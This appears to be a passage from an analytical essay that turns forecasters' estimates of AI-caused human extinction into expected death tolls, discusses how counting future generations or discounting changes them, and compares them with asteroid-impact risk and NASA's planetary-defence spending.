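The timing of extinction matters far more if only people alive now are counted. If those who survive to 2100 had ten years left on average, people alive now would lose at most 24 billion years of life from extinction in that year, compared with 332 billion if it happened today. Most of the superforecasters' risk falls late in the century, when people now alive would have few years left. Lewis therefore says that counting only people alive now makes the estimate of harm particularly sensitive to extinction in the near future.

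Bostrom uses years of life to argue for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, reasonably soon. An expected death toll includes the deaths that AI might cause but not those it might prevent. If the chance of extinction is 0.38 per cent, the average person, with 40 years left to live, loses 0.0038 × 40 years, or about 55 days, of expected life. A medical advance that added two months to the average life would more than offset this loss. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would allow an average of about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise people's life expectancy compared with never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to the average of 40, the limit would be about 33 per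 cent.

The argument depends on medicine that nobody has yet developed, and the calculation compares only two options, launching now and never launching. Bostrom also models delays that would make AI safer, and finds that when the initial risk is low, waiting more than a couple of months is rarely worthwhile. But someone could also reduce the risk without delay, for instance by paying for better safety tests during development. Such a measure would prevent some of the 31.5 million expected deaths without giving up any of the benefits. That death toll is therefore a reasonable starting point for asking what precautions are worth, even for someone who accepts Bostrom's case for speed.

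### Why the median can mislead

All the group estimates in the table are medians, meaning the middle answer when a group's answers are put in order. The median stays the same however extreme the highest answers are. Calculating expected deaths requires the mean, at least for anyone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right.

If nine out of ten forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 10 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent, which implies 8.3 million expected deaths. Someone with no reason to trust one forecaster more than another should give the low figure a nine-in-ten chance of being right and the high figure a one-in-ten chance. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.9 × 0.1 per cent + 0.1 × 10 per cent, or 1.09 per cent, which is the mean of the ten estimates. That implies about 90 million expected deaths, nearly eleven times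 as many as the median does.

Over 90 per cent of that larger toll comes from the tenth forecaster's answer. If that forecaster was careless or misread the question, the mean is a bad guide, and the median is attractive mainly because it protects against such answers. The mean gives all the forecasters equal weight, but even someone who gave the tenth only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right would put the risk at about 0.2 per cent and the toll at 16.5 million, double the median's 8.3 million. Only someone virtually certain that the tenth forecaster was wrong would arrive at the median's figure.

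The gap between median and mean in the real tournament was almost as large. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's published data, converts each participant's estimate for 2100 into a yearly risk. It covers 163 participants, both experts and superforecasters, and leaves out the seven who answered exactly zero.

In the remaining answers, the median annual risk of extinction by AI is 0.0129 per cent and the mean is 0.120 per cent. For a population of 8.3 billion, the median implies about 1.1 million expected deaths a year and the mean about 10 million. Both figures are higher than the superforecasters' 426,000, partly because they include the experts' answers.

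The same analysis gives a geometric mean yearly risk of 0.00548 per cent, or about 455,000 deaths a year. A geometric mean is found by multiplying the answers together and taking a root. It gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does and more to very low ones, and some participants gave yearly risks below one in a trillion. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers were, so it is a poor basis for an expected death toll.

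The answers behind the 5 per cent median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were skewed in the same direction, with a mean of 16.2 per cent according to *Is It So Much to Ask*, an essay on combining forecasts of extinction risk. The essay also notes that the respondents' median date for AI matching humans at all tasks was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of human labour was 2116. This suggests that many had not thought carefully about their answers, which is a reason to be wary of the mean, since it counts careless answers at full weight. The median tolls in the table therefore reflect a typical forecaster's view, and the group's combined expectation could be several times higher.

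### Disasters that leave survivors

Extinction estimates also leave out disasters that kill a large part of humanity but not nearly all of it. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 per cent. Subtracting the 0.38 per cent for extinction leaves 1.75 per cent for catastrophes with many survivors. Each would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people at today's population. This adds at least 14.5 million expected deaths, bringing the total to about 46 million, or 622,000 a year.

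Hadshar also gives the superforecasters' forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 (0.01 per cent) and by 2050 (0.73 per cent), and the same calculation works for those dates.

| By | Expected deaths from extinction | From other catastrophes, at least | Total, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8,300 | 82,000 | 90,000 |
| 2050 | 2.5 million | 5.8 million | 8.3 million |
| 2100 | 31.5 million | 14.5 million | 46 million |

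Extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the expected deaths by 2100 but less than a tenth of those by 2030. Judging the near-term danger by the extinction estimate alone would therefore miss most of the deaths that the same forecasters expected.

The totals are rough because the difference between two medians may not equal the median difference. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2 and 10 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 0.1, 1.5 and 0.2 per cent respectively. The medians are 2 and 0.2 per cent, which differ by 1.8 points, but the median of the forecasters' individual differences (0.9, 0.5 and 9.8 points) is 0.9. Subtracting means would be exact. The subtraction should also exclude any extinction too gradual to count as a catastrophe.

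However, assuming that each catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity lowers the total, since a tenth is the minimum. If these disasters killed half of humanity on average, they would add about 73 million expected deaths by 2100 instead of 14.5 million, and the total would be 104 million. The totals also exclude disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity, such as one that kills 500 million people.

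A similar calculation from the 2026 survey needs no subtraction. Even if every AI catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the median expert's estimate of 2 per cent by 2100 under slow progress implies 16.6 million expected deaths, and the estimate of 10 per cent under rapid progress implies 83 million. For 2030 the figures are 664,000 and 8.3 million, far above the 90,000 that the superforecasters' 2022 answers imply. The experts in the two surveys were different people from those superforecasters, so the increase does not show that anyone changed their mind.

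It is also unclear which deaths to attribute to AI. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each expert's estimate for AI catastrophes with the same person's estimate for catastrophes from any cause. The median expert attributed about 30 per cent of the total risk to AI if progress was slow and 67 per cent if it was rapid. Some who gave high shares argued that AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. If someone used AI to design a virus, the expected tolls for AI and for pandemics could both include its victims, so adding the tolls would count those deaths twice.

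## How does the toll change when future generations count?

The tolls so far count only people whom a disaster would kill. Extinction would also prevent all later births. Other disasters would prevent far fewer, because the survivors would go on having children.

The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference with two imaginary wars, which David Thorstad describes in *High risk, low reward*. One war kills 99 per cent of humanity and the other kills everyone. At today's population, the second would kill 83 million more people than the first, about one per cent more. Parfit still thought it many times worse, because it would prevent so many future lives.

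Kent asked readers of the collider paper a similar question and thought people had not debated it enough for anyone to know the general opinion. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, later asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. On the whole, they wanted to prevent human extinction but did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity but allowed it to recover. More of them considered extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. People who think about human extinction may focus on those who would die and so overlook those who would never be born.

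### Estimating the number of future lives

Kent assumed that humanity would last for the billion years the Earth has left, with a steady population of ten billion and lives of 100 years. That gives 10^10 × 10^9 ÷ 100 = 10^17 future lives. Kent counts a 700-year life as seven 100-year lives, so longer lifespans would not change the total. The estimate leaves out any migration to other planets.

Kent gave future lives the same weight as present ones because he saw no good reason to prefer an unknown person alive now to an unknown person born later. British rules on radioactive waste similarly give people at any future date at least as much protection as people alive now. Kent derived a risk limit of 1 in 10^15 a year from those rules, and including future lives tightened it to 1 in 10^22. But he counted those lives as if humanity would certainly last a billion years, though he had assumed only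 a reasonable chance that it would.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, gives a much lower figure for a humanity that never leaves the Earth. Mammal species typically last between one and ten million years, and species closely related to ours have lasted about one million, so Newberry uses a million years, or 10,000 centuries. Newberry also assumes 11 billion lives in each century, because the United Nations was then projecting a population of about 11 billion in 2100. That makes 110 trillion future lives, which Newberry rounds to 100 trillion (10^14), a thousand times the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. Our World in Data also estimates about 100 trillion births, using a slightly shorter future of 800,000 years. Its estimate falls to 9.1 trillion if the world population is one billion instead of 11 billion.

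A million years is an estimate of how long humanity would last if only natural dangers threatened it. People might destroy themselves much sooner, or they might learn to prevent disasters that have ended other species. Newberry argues that these possibilities do not cancel out, because self-destruction can remove at most the million years, while better protection could add hundreds of millions.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put numbers on this imbalance in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a philosophical defence of giving priority to the far future. A 50 per cent chance of no future lives only halves the expected number, while a 1 per cent chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper shows that even a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, with ten billion lives per century, gives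 100 trillion expected lives. This is a thousandth of Kent's total, so someone who thinks Kent's future very unlikely can still accept Newberry's figure.

Newberry's estimate for a humanity that fills the solar system is far larger and far more speculative. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth. Newberry calculates that if people could capture that output and live in artificial habitats, there could be about 2 × 10^19 lives per century. Newberry assumes that such a civilisation would last at least one million years and at most five billion, when the Sun will leave its present stable phase. Taking about 2.5 billion years as the average gives 5 × 10^26 lives, which Newberry rounds to 10^27.

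No known law of physics rules this out, but nobody has built anything like the necessary habitats, and people might not want to fill them. Even so, a one-in-a-million chance of this future would contribute 10^21 expected lives, ten million times the Earth-bound figure. An estimate that includes this future therefore depends almost entirely on how likely someone thinks space settlement is.

### Multiplying by the low estimates

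If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, the Earth-bound figure, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100 implies an expected loss of 380 billion future lives, compared with 31.5 million expected deaths among people now alive. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 per cent implies an expected loss of ten billion future lives. That is more than the 8.3 billion people now alive, even though the estimate leaves a 99.99 per cent chance that AI will not cause extinction. Spread over the 74 years to 2100, the loss is 135 million future lives a year, more than twice the number of people who now die each year from all causes.

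Counting future lives in this way multiplies the toll from any extinction risk by about 12,000 (100 trillion divided by 8.3 billion). If AI is a thousand times as likely as an asteroid to end humanity, its expected toll from extinction is a thousand times as large whether or not future lives count. By contrast, the toll from a nuclear accident hardly changes, because although some of the people it killed would have had children, humanity would continue. The ratio of an extinction risk's toll to a nuclear accident's therefore rises about 12,000-fold.

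Counting future generations multiplies only the part of a risk's toll that comes from extinction. That part may be small for asteroid impacts and pandemics, which can kill many people without killing everyone. The same is true of AI. In the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts, extinction accounts for less than a tenth of the deaths expected from AI by 2030. When future lives are included, the expected loss from extinction rises to 100 million lives, while the expected toll from disasters with many survivors remains at least 82,000 deaths. Extinction then accounts for almost all of the toll, unless a lesser disaster could also permanently shrink the population or stop civilisation from recovering.

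A loss of 100 trillion lives may also be too high for these forecasts. The tournament's definition of extinction allowed for a few thousand survivors, whose descendants might repopulate the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI that killed everyone could go on to settle other planets with a vast workforce of AI systems, whose lives might matter morally if they were conscious. An asteroid would leave no such successors. The loss from human extinction caused by AI therefore depends partly on whether these successors would be conscious and how well their lives would go.

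### Do people who never live lose anything?

On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction harms the people it kills, but it cannot harm people who never exist. Anyone who takes this view can accept Newberry's arithmetic and still leave the expected toll at 31.5 million.

Kent acknowledged the problem by asking who would be harmed by the loss of future generations. He answered that it would harm both the people who would never exist and the present generation, who would have no successors, but conceded that both ideas raise difficulties. The harm to the present generation fits more easily into a person-affecting view. People now alive care about projects they expect others to finish, and about the families and cultures they hope will outlast them. These losses could make extinction worse than its death toll suggests, but they hardly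 justify multiplying the toll by 12,000.

A common reply is that the strictest person-affecting views have unacceptable consequences. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries almost no one alive would have existed under a different policy. Suppose a government buries poisonous waste that makes people ill in 500 years. If the sick people owe their existence to that policy, a strict view gives no grounds for saying that the policy made things worse. Greaves and MacAskill reject such views because they provide no way to compare outcomes that contain different people.

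Broader person-affecting views avoid this by matching the people in one outcome with counterparts in the other. On these views, burying the waste can be wrong because the people living in 500 years would be worse off than their counterparts. Extinction is still not a loss to the unborn, because people who never live have no counterparts. Greaves and MacAskill respond that AI could also leave a large population living badly for a very long time, which would matter on these broader views. That is a good reason for someone who holds such a view to care about AI, but it concerns a different disaster and adds nothing to the toll from extinction. The waste example works against the strictest views, but a reasonable person could still hold a broader one.

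### Discounting distant lives

Economists often give benefits less weight the further in the future they come. One reason is that people in the future may be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them, but this does not make their lives less important. Discounting reduces the toll only if it gives a life less weight merely because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference.

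Even a low discount rate greatly reduces the toll. At 11 billion lives per century, 110 million people are born each year. With a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, next year's births count as 110 million ÷ 1.01, the following year's as 110 million ÷ 1.01², and so on. However long the series continues, its total never exceeds 110 million ÷ 0.01, which is 11 billion. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the expected loss of future lives therefore falls from 380 billion to about 42 million, not much more than the 31.5 million deaths.

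Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument, but they believe there is almost a consensus among moral philosophers that the rate should be zero. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate.

The main problem with any positive discount rate is that it compounds. At 1 per cent a year, Lewis's thousand-year bomb would have to kill about 21,000 people to be as bad as one that kills a single person now. Few people would defend this as a view about the value of lives. A preference for one's own contemporaries is easier to defend, but it would not have to keep growing the further in the future people live, and Greaves and MacAskill doubt that it could justify enough discounting to change their conclusion.

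### Thorstad's argument about later risks

Even if every future life counts in full, the toll depends on whether humanity would otherwise last long enough for those lives to be lived. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that large estimates of the number of future lives leave this out. Humanity could survive AI this century and still die out from another danger within a million years. For humanity to have even a 50 per cent chance of lasting Kent's billion years, the average risk of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 14 million per century.

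Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent in every later century. Humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the next one. It has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two, since 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64, and a 51 per cent chance of surviving three. Adding these chances together gives the expected number of centuries that humanity will complete:

0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

If each century has ten billion lives, the expected future contains 40 billion lives instead of 100 trillion. At a constant risk r, the expected number of centuries is (1 − r) ÷ r. The table applies Thorstad's formula to two of the low AI estimates, treating each as the chance that humanity never reaches these later centuries.

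| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Expected future lives | Loss at 0.38% | Loss at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40 billion | 152 million | 4 million |
| 1% | 99 | 990 billion | 3.8 billion | 99 million |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10 trillion | 38 billion | 1 billion |
| None for a million years | 10,000 | 100 trillion | 380 billion | 10 billion |

Even if the later risk of extinction is 20 per cent, the expected loss of future lives is nearly five times the number of expected deaths. But a 0.01 per cent estimate for extinction from AI no longer implies an expected loss larger than the present population unless the later risk is extremely low.

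The argument counts most against people who think the danger is high and will stay high. *High risk, low reward* considers a case in which every century carries the same risk and people can reduce the risk only in their own century. Removing all of this century's risk then adds exactly one century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Extinction is less likely at the lower level, but it would destroy a much longer future. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, both now and later, therefore has more reason to expect a long future than someone who thinks the risk is high in every century.

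The usual reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Many people who worry about extinction believe humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which new technology is dangerous until people learn to control it. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives humanity only a one-in-ten chance of being able to reduce the risk to almost nothing, and a one-in-ten chance of surviving other dangers until then. Together these reduce the expected future to a hundredth of its full size. For Newberry's Earth-bound humanity, that would still leave a trillion lives, 25 times as many as under a constant risk of 20 per cent.

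Chappell (2025) makes a similar point in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, using Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed reasoning. A model that predicts a short future might be wrong, and even a 1 per cent chance of a very long future can account for most of the expected lives.

Thorstad considers the evidence for a time of perils weak. The timing also matters, because at a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity would have only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving 20 centuries to reach safety. One reader of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog added that the reply needs more assumptions than the original argument, including that powerful AI, used well, could remove nearly all other risks. Someone whose extinction estimate is low because they doubt that such AI is possible cannot also rely on it to protect humanity. Bentham's Bulldog is right that a small chance of lasting safety matters a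 great deal, but that chance is at least as hard to estimate as the extinction risk.

Thorstad also questions the assumption of a steady population. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that birth rates now normal in much of the world would make the population fall faster and further than most people realise. Their projections, as Thorstad reports them, imply only 20 to 30 billion future births if the average settles at 1.66 children per woman, and only about 30 billion even at 1.8. An extinction estimate of 0.38 per cent would then imply an expected loss of 76 to 114 million future lives, and 0.01 per cent would imply two to three million.

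In such a shrinking world, Thorstad adds, wars and famines might reduce the number of future lives by as much as a tenth or a hundredth of what extinction would. The difference between extinction and other disasters would then be far smaller than the multiplication by 12,000 implies. But Spears and Geruso see depopulation as a threat to the long-term future, not as a reason to care less about it. Their low total depends on birth rates staying below replacement for centuries, and Newberry's depends on a steady population for a million years, neither of which is a safe prediction.

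### Giving future lives no weight

If future lives have no weight, the expected tolls calculated from deaths alone do not change. The ranking of two risks that could only end in total extinction also stays the same, because both tolls shrink by the same factor. Comparisons with disasters that leave survivors do change. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone is only twice as bad as the same chance of killing half of humanity if future lives are excluded, but about 24,000 times as bad if 100 trillion of them are included.

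Giving future lives even a small weight can greatly increase the toll, depending on how many there would be. If each counted for a thousandth of a present life, the 380 billion future lives lost in expectation at a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction would count for 380 million, about twelve times the 31.5 million expected deaths. If there would be only 30 billion future lives, the same weight would add 114,000.

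## How does AI compare with asteroid impacts and the money spent on them?

Asteroids are a useful first comparison because a large enough one could kill everyone, and astronomers can count the objects and calculate the risk. The impact of an object about 10 kilometres across probably wiped out the dinosaurs some 65 million years ago. Most near-Earth objects, meaning asteroids and comets whose orbits pass close to the Earth's, are far smaller.

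### From counting asteroids to expected deaths

Expected deaths from asteroid impacts depend on how many objects there are of each size, how often one hits the Earth, and how many people it would kill. The US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) explains how astronomers estimate each of these. Telescopes miss objects that are too faint or too close to the Sun in the sky, so astronomers estimate the total from the number they have found and the share they expect to have missed. They estimated that about 940 near-Earth objects were more than a kilometre wide. On average, each has a chance of about 1.6 in a billion of hitting the Earth in a given year. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of about 1.5 in a million that one of them hits, or one impact roughly every 700,000 years.

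| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Scale of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 2,000 years | Local |
| 140 metres | 30,000 years | Regional |
| 300 metres | 100,000 years | Continental |
| 1 kilometre | 700,000 years | Possibly global |
| 5 kilometres | 30 million years | Global |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years | Mass extinction |

Deaths are harder to estimate. Researchers simulate impacts at random points on a map of the world's population, and about three-quarters of the impacts kill nobody because they hit the ocean or empty land. Beyond a certain size, however, an asteroid could start fires and darken the sky across the world, killing people wherever it landed. The model behind the National Research Council's figures assumes that this happens with asteroids at least 1.5 kilometres across, with a tenth of humanity dying at that size and everyone dying above 10 kilometres.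 Some research suggests that global damage begins only at 2 or 3 kilometres, so the assumption is cautious.

The expected death toll from asteroid impacts is calculated by multiplying the deaths from each size of impact by its yearly frequency and adding up the results. Before astronomers began searching systematically, it was more than 1,000 deaths a year, mostly from the rare impacts with global effects. By 2010 it had fallen to 91. The National Research Council lists this beside 3 to 7 deaths a year from shark attacks and 36,000 from earthquakes, which are based on recorded deaths. No impact in recorded history has killed a significant number of people, so the 91 is a calculated average over many thousands of years, nearly all of them with no deaths.

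*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of how often objects more than 140 metres wide hit the Earth. The team simulated five million objects for 150 years, and three hit, which is a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year. With about 22,800 real objects of this size, that implies about nine impacts every 100,000 years. The team's range is six to twelve, the rates implied by two and four hits. Three hits would be plausible at any true rate from about 2 to 27 per 100,000 years, so the result does not conflict with the National Research Council's rate of about three.

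Nugent and colleagues did not convert their rate into expected deaths because they thought an average would hide the difference between common local disasters and rare global ones. A 140-metre object that strikes over the ocean might kill nobody, while a slightly larger one has a small chance of affecting a million people if it hits a crowded region.

### What a survey changes

The estimated toll fell from over 1,000 to 91 although no asteroid had changed course. Each asteroid either will or will not hit the Earth in the next hundred years, but until astronomers find it, they can only give it the average chance for objects like it. Once they have tracked its orbit and found that it will miss, they can remove it from the calculation. The National Research Council compares this to looking both ways before crossing a street, which does not change the traffic but lets you see whether it is safe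 to cross.

By 2010, astronomers had found nearly 85 per cent of the objects more than a kilometre wide, and none of them threatened the Earth within a century. The 15 per cent still missing accounted for about half of the remaining 91 expected deaths a year, and smaller objects accounted for the rest. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, reports that by 2021 surveys had found over 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, very probably including every one more than 10 kilometres wide. The table gives the chance of an impact in the next century, before and after accounting for the survey results.

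| Size of asteroid | Before the surveys | After the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 kilometres | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Over 10 kilometres | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million |

More complete surveys should have lowered the expected toll below 91 deaths a year, but Newberry's figures imply about 160. They are higher because Newberry follows a 1992 NASA report in assuming that the impact of any asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres across would kill a quarter of humanity. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is small for a disaster that nobody has observed.

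The surveys have also made comets a larger share of the remaining danger. Long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, made up less than about 1 per cent of the original risk. They are hard to catalogue because they spend most of their time far away, and astronomers would have at most a few years' warning of an impact.

### AI's expected toll beside the asteroid toll

Most of the low extinction estimates for AI still imply far more expected deaths than asteroids do.

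| Extinction estimate for AI | Annualised toll | Multiple of the 91 deaths from asteroids |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 426,000 | 4,700 |
| LeCun, below 0.01% (2100 assumed) | Up to 11,000 | Up to 120 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.0001% by 2030 | 2,100 | 23 |
| Thorstad, 0.00002% by 2070 | 38 | 0.4 |

AI and asteroids would have equal expected death tolls if the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 were about 1 in 1.2 million. At any higher probability, AI's expected toll would be larger. This comparison makes AI look slightly less deadly than it should, because the asteroid toll includes impacts of every size while the AI toll includes only extinction.

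At the rate estimated by Nugent and colleagues, there is about a 0.67 per cent chance that an object more than 140 metres wide will hit Earth by 2100. Astronomers have found between 38 and 55 per cent of these objects and expect none of them to hit, which leaves a 0.3 to 0.4 per cent chance of a hit by an undiscovered one. The superforecasters thought AI about as likely to cause human extinction this century, at 0.38 per cent. Such an asteroid would probably kill few people or none, while extinction would kill more than eight billion.

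The asteroid probability rests on much stronger evidence than the AI probability. Ernst Öpik, an astronomer, estimated in 1958 that objects more than 130 metres wide hit the Earth about 4.6 times every 100,000 years. Two recent studies cited by Nugent and colleagues put the rate for objects over 140 metres at 4. Decades of new telescopes and thousands of discoveries have hardly changed the estimate. The 2022 tournament's forecasters, by contrast, disagreed enormously about AI. The asteroid toll could be several times too high or too low, mainly because of the assumptions about deaths. The AI toll implied by 0.38 per cent could be thousands of times too high, or up to about 260 times too low, since a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

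### What governments spend

NASA's main new project for finding asteroids is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope. Kiraly (2026) reports in *You just saved NASA's budget* that Congress gave the telescope $300 million for the 2026 fiscal year, $33.7 million more than the White House had requested. NASA was still developing the spacecraft in October (NASA, 2026).

Congress has not yet settled the budget for 2027. A House committee's bill includes $283.7 million for the telescope (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*), a sum that *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* describes as a minimum. In November, senators proposed raising NASA's science budget from $7.25 billion to $7.43 billion (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). A temporary measure keeps NASA's funding flat until 11 December 2026, and a senior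 senator expects another to last into February or March (The Planetary Society, *Save NASA Science Action Hub*).

The $300 million is a minimum for the world's spending on planetary defence. It covers one telescope and leaves out NASA's other work on asteroids and all spending by Europe and other countries. Even so, it is about half of what Newberry estimates all the surveys cost from the mid-1990s to about 2019, which was roughly $600 million.

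Dividing $300 million by 91 gives about $3.3 million a year for each expected death. This is not the cost of saving a life, because some of the 91 deaths would come from comets and other objects that the telescope may never find, and finding an asteroid saves lives only if people can then do something about it.

### Newberry's cost per life saved

To estimate the cost of saving a life, Newberry asks what the past surveys were worth before anyone knew what they would find. There was a small chance that they would discover a large asteroid on its way to the Earth, and a further chance that the warning would allow people to prevent the deaths. The formula is

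cost per life saved = cost ÷ (P × D × A),

where P is the chance of an impact in the next century, D is the number of people it would kill, and A is the chance that early detection averts those deaths.

Newberry sets P at 1 in 5,000, the figure from before the surveys, and D at 1.9 billion, a quarter of a world population of 7.5 billion. Multiplying these gives 380,000 expected deaths over the century. With A at 1 in 20, the surveys could be expected to save 19,000 people at a cost of $600 million, or about $31,600 per person.

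The weakest input is A, set at 1 in 20. Newberry calls this value a placeholder, chosen because there is little evidence for a precise figure and nobody has ever averted an impact. The answer is directly proportional to A.

| Chance that a warning averts the deaths | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $3,200 |
| 1 in 20 | $31,600 |
| 1 in 200 | $316,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $3.2 million |
| 1 in 9,000 | $14.2 million |

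The last figure is the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. By that standard, the surveys were worth their cost even if a warning had only a 1-in-9,000 chance of preventing the deaths. That conclusion doesn't require a precise value for A, but the $31,600 figure is little more than an illustration.

There is now some evidence that people can deflect an asteroid. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into an asteroid moon about 150 metres wide, changing its speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. But Newberry's calculation concerns asteroids at least a kilometre wide. A kilometre-wide asteroid would have about 300 times the mass of DART's target, so the same collision would change its speed by less than a hundredth of a millimetre per second. Deflecting it would require many such spacecraft, a more powerful method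 or a very long warning. If deflection failed, people could save some lives by building shelters or evacuating the areas likely to be hit hardest.

The other inputs matter less. Newberry's inputs imply 3,800 deaths a year before the surveys, while the National Research Council's estimate is over 1,000. With the council's figure, the cost per life saved would be at most about $120,000. Newberry also leaves out the cost of deflection. A $100 billion mission would add only $20 million to the expected cost, since there was a 1-in-5,000 chance of needing it. Preparing in advance adds more, because governments pay for it whether or not an asteroid is coming. Including DART's $324.5 million would raise the cost per life saved to about $49,000.

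Newberry's estimate for future surveys is less convincing because it treats a fall in the estimated risk as lives saved. Newberry supposes that finding the remaining large asteroids would cost $1.2 billion and reduce the 16,000 deaths expected over the next century to nearly zero, at $75,000 per life saved. But if the survey found that all the remaining asteroids would miss, the estimated risk would fall to zero without anyone being saved. The survey saves lives only if an asteroid is on course to hit Earth and people can stop it. With the same 1-in-20 chance as before, it would save about 800 lives, at $1.5 million each. That is still well below $14.2 million, but it is about 48 times the cost per life saved by the past surveys, which dealt with the largest part of the risk first.

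All these figures exclude future generations. Newberry estimates that the past surveys cost $18,000 per life if future generations are included and humanity stays on Earth. This estimate counts only impacts by asteroids larger than 10 kilometres and assumes that each has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction.

### Is AI less likely to kill everyone than an asteroid?

LeCun estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at below 0.01 per cent, and said an asteroid was more likely to do so. Taken literally, the asteroid comparison implies a far smaller risk than 0.01 per cent. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide has a 1-in-1.5-million chance of hitting the Earth in an average century, and 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000, is 150 times as high. The table treats both figures as chances per century and multiplies each by 8.3 billion people to get expected deaths.

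| Upper limit on the chance of AI extinction | Per century | Expected deaths per century |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figure | 1 in 10,000 | 830,000 |
| A 10-kilometre impact in an average century | 1 in 1.5 million | 5,500 |
| The same impact, given what surveys have found | 1 in 150 million | 55 |

The 0.01 per cent limit and the remark about asteroids are consistent, since anything less likely than a 10-kilometre impact also has a probability below 0.01 per cent. But they lead to opposite conclusions about which danger is worse. Under the 0.01 per cent limit, AI could account for up to 8,300 expected deaths a year, about 90 times the toll from asteroids of all sizes. Under the remark, the most it could account for is 55 a year, which is below the asteroid toll, or only about one every two years if the comparison is with the risk that remains after the surveys.

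Even those limits assume that a 10-kilometre impact would kill everyone. People live in many different places and have technology that might help some of them survive, so Newberry assumes only that such an impact has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. If the chance is exactly 1 per cent, the remark, taken literally, would put the risk from AI below 1 in 15 billion per century.

Such confidence about AI is hard to justify, and Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments shows why. Suppose the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is right if LeCun's reasoning is wrong. The chance that his reasoning is wrong would then have to be less than about 1 in 5,700 for the overall risk to stay below 1 in 1.5 million. An astronomer can support a number that small with a record of craters and a catalogue of orbits, but LeCun has no comparable evidence about AI.

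LeCun may not have meant the asteroid comparison so precisely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports his later view that any guess is a wild one, but that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Few people think nuclear war is as unlikely as a 10-kilometre impact, so the nuclear comparison is consistent with a much higher risk from AI. The 0.01 per cent is therefore best read as "very unlikely", and the 830,000 expected deaths as what follows from treating that phrase as a number.

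### The asteroid test

Some people involved in safety policy for the Brookhaven and CERN colliders considered using the risk from asteroids to decide which man-made risks are acceptable. Kent calls the general idea the argument of dominant risk. In one version, a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks people already face. In a stricter version, it must be smaller than the natural risks that nobody can avoid, and some supporters say it must be far smaller.

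The asteroid test applies this idea to extinction. Kent cites an estimate that a 10-kilometre asteroid has about a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth each year. Some people might survive the impact, so the risk of extinction is lower, perhaps 1 in a billion per year. A man-made risk of extinction passes the test if it is below that level, which is about eight expected deaths a year at today's population.

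Almost none of the published AI estimates would fall within the limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 50,000 times too high, and LeCun's ceiling is more than a thousand times too high. Even Thorstad's one in five million by 2070 is four or five times the limit, although it would fall within a limit of 1 in 100 million, which assumes that a 10-kilometre impact would leave no survivors. Only estimates at or very near zero, such as Andreessen's and Booch's, are clearly low enough.

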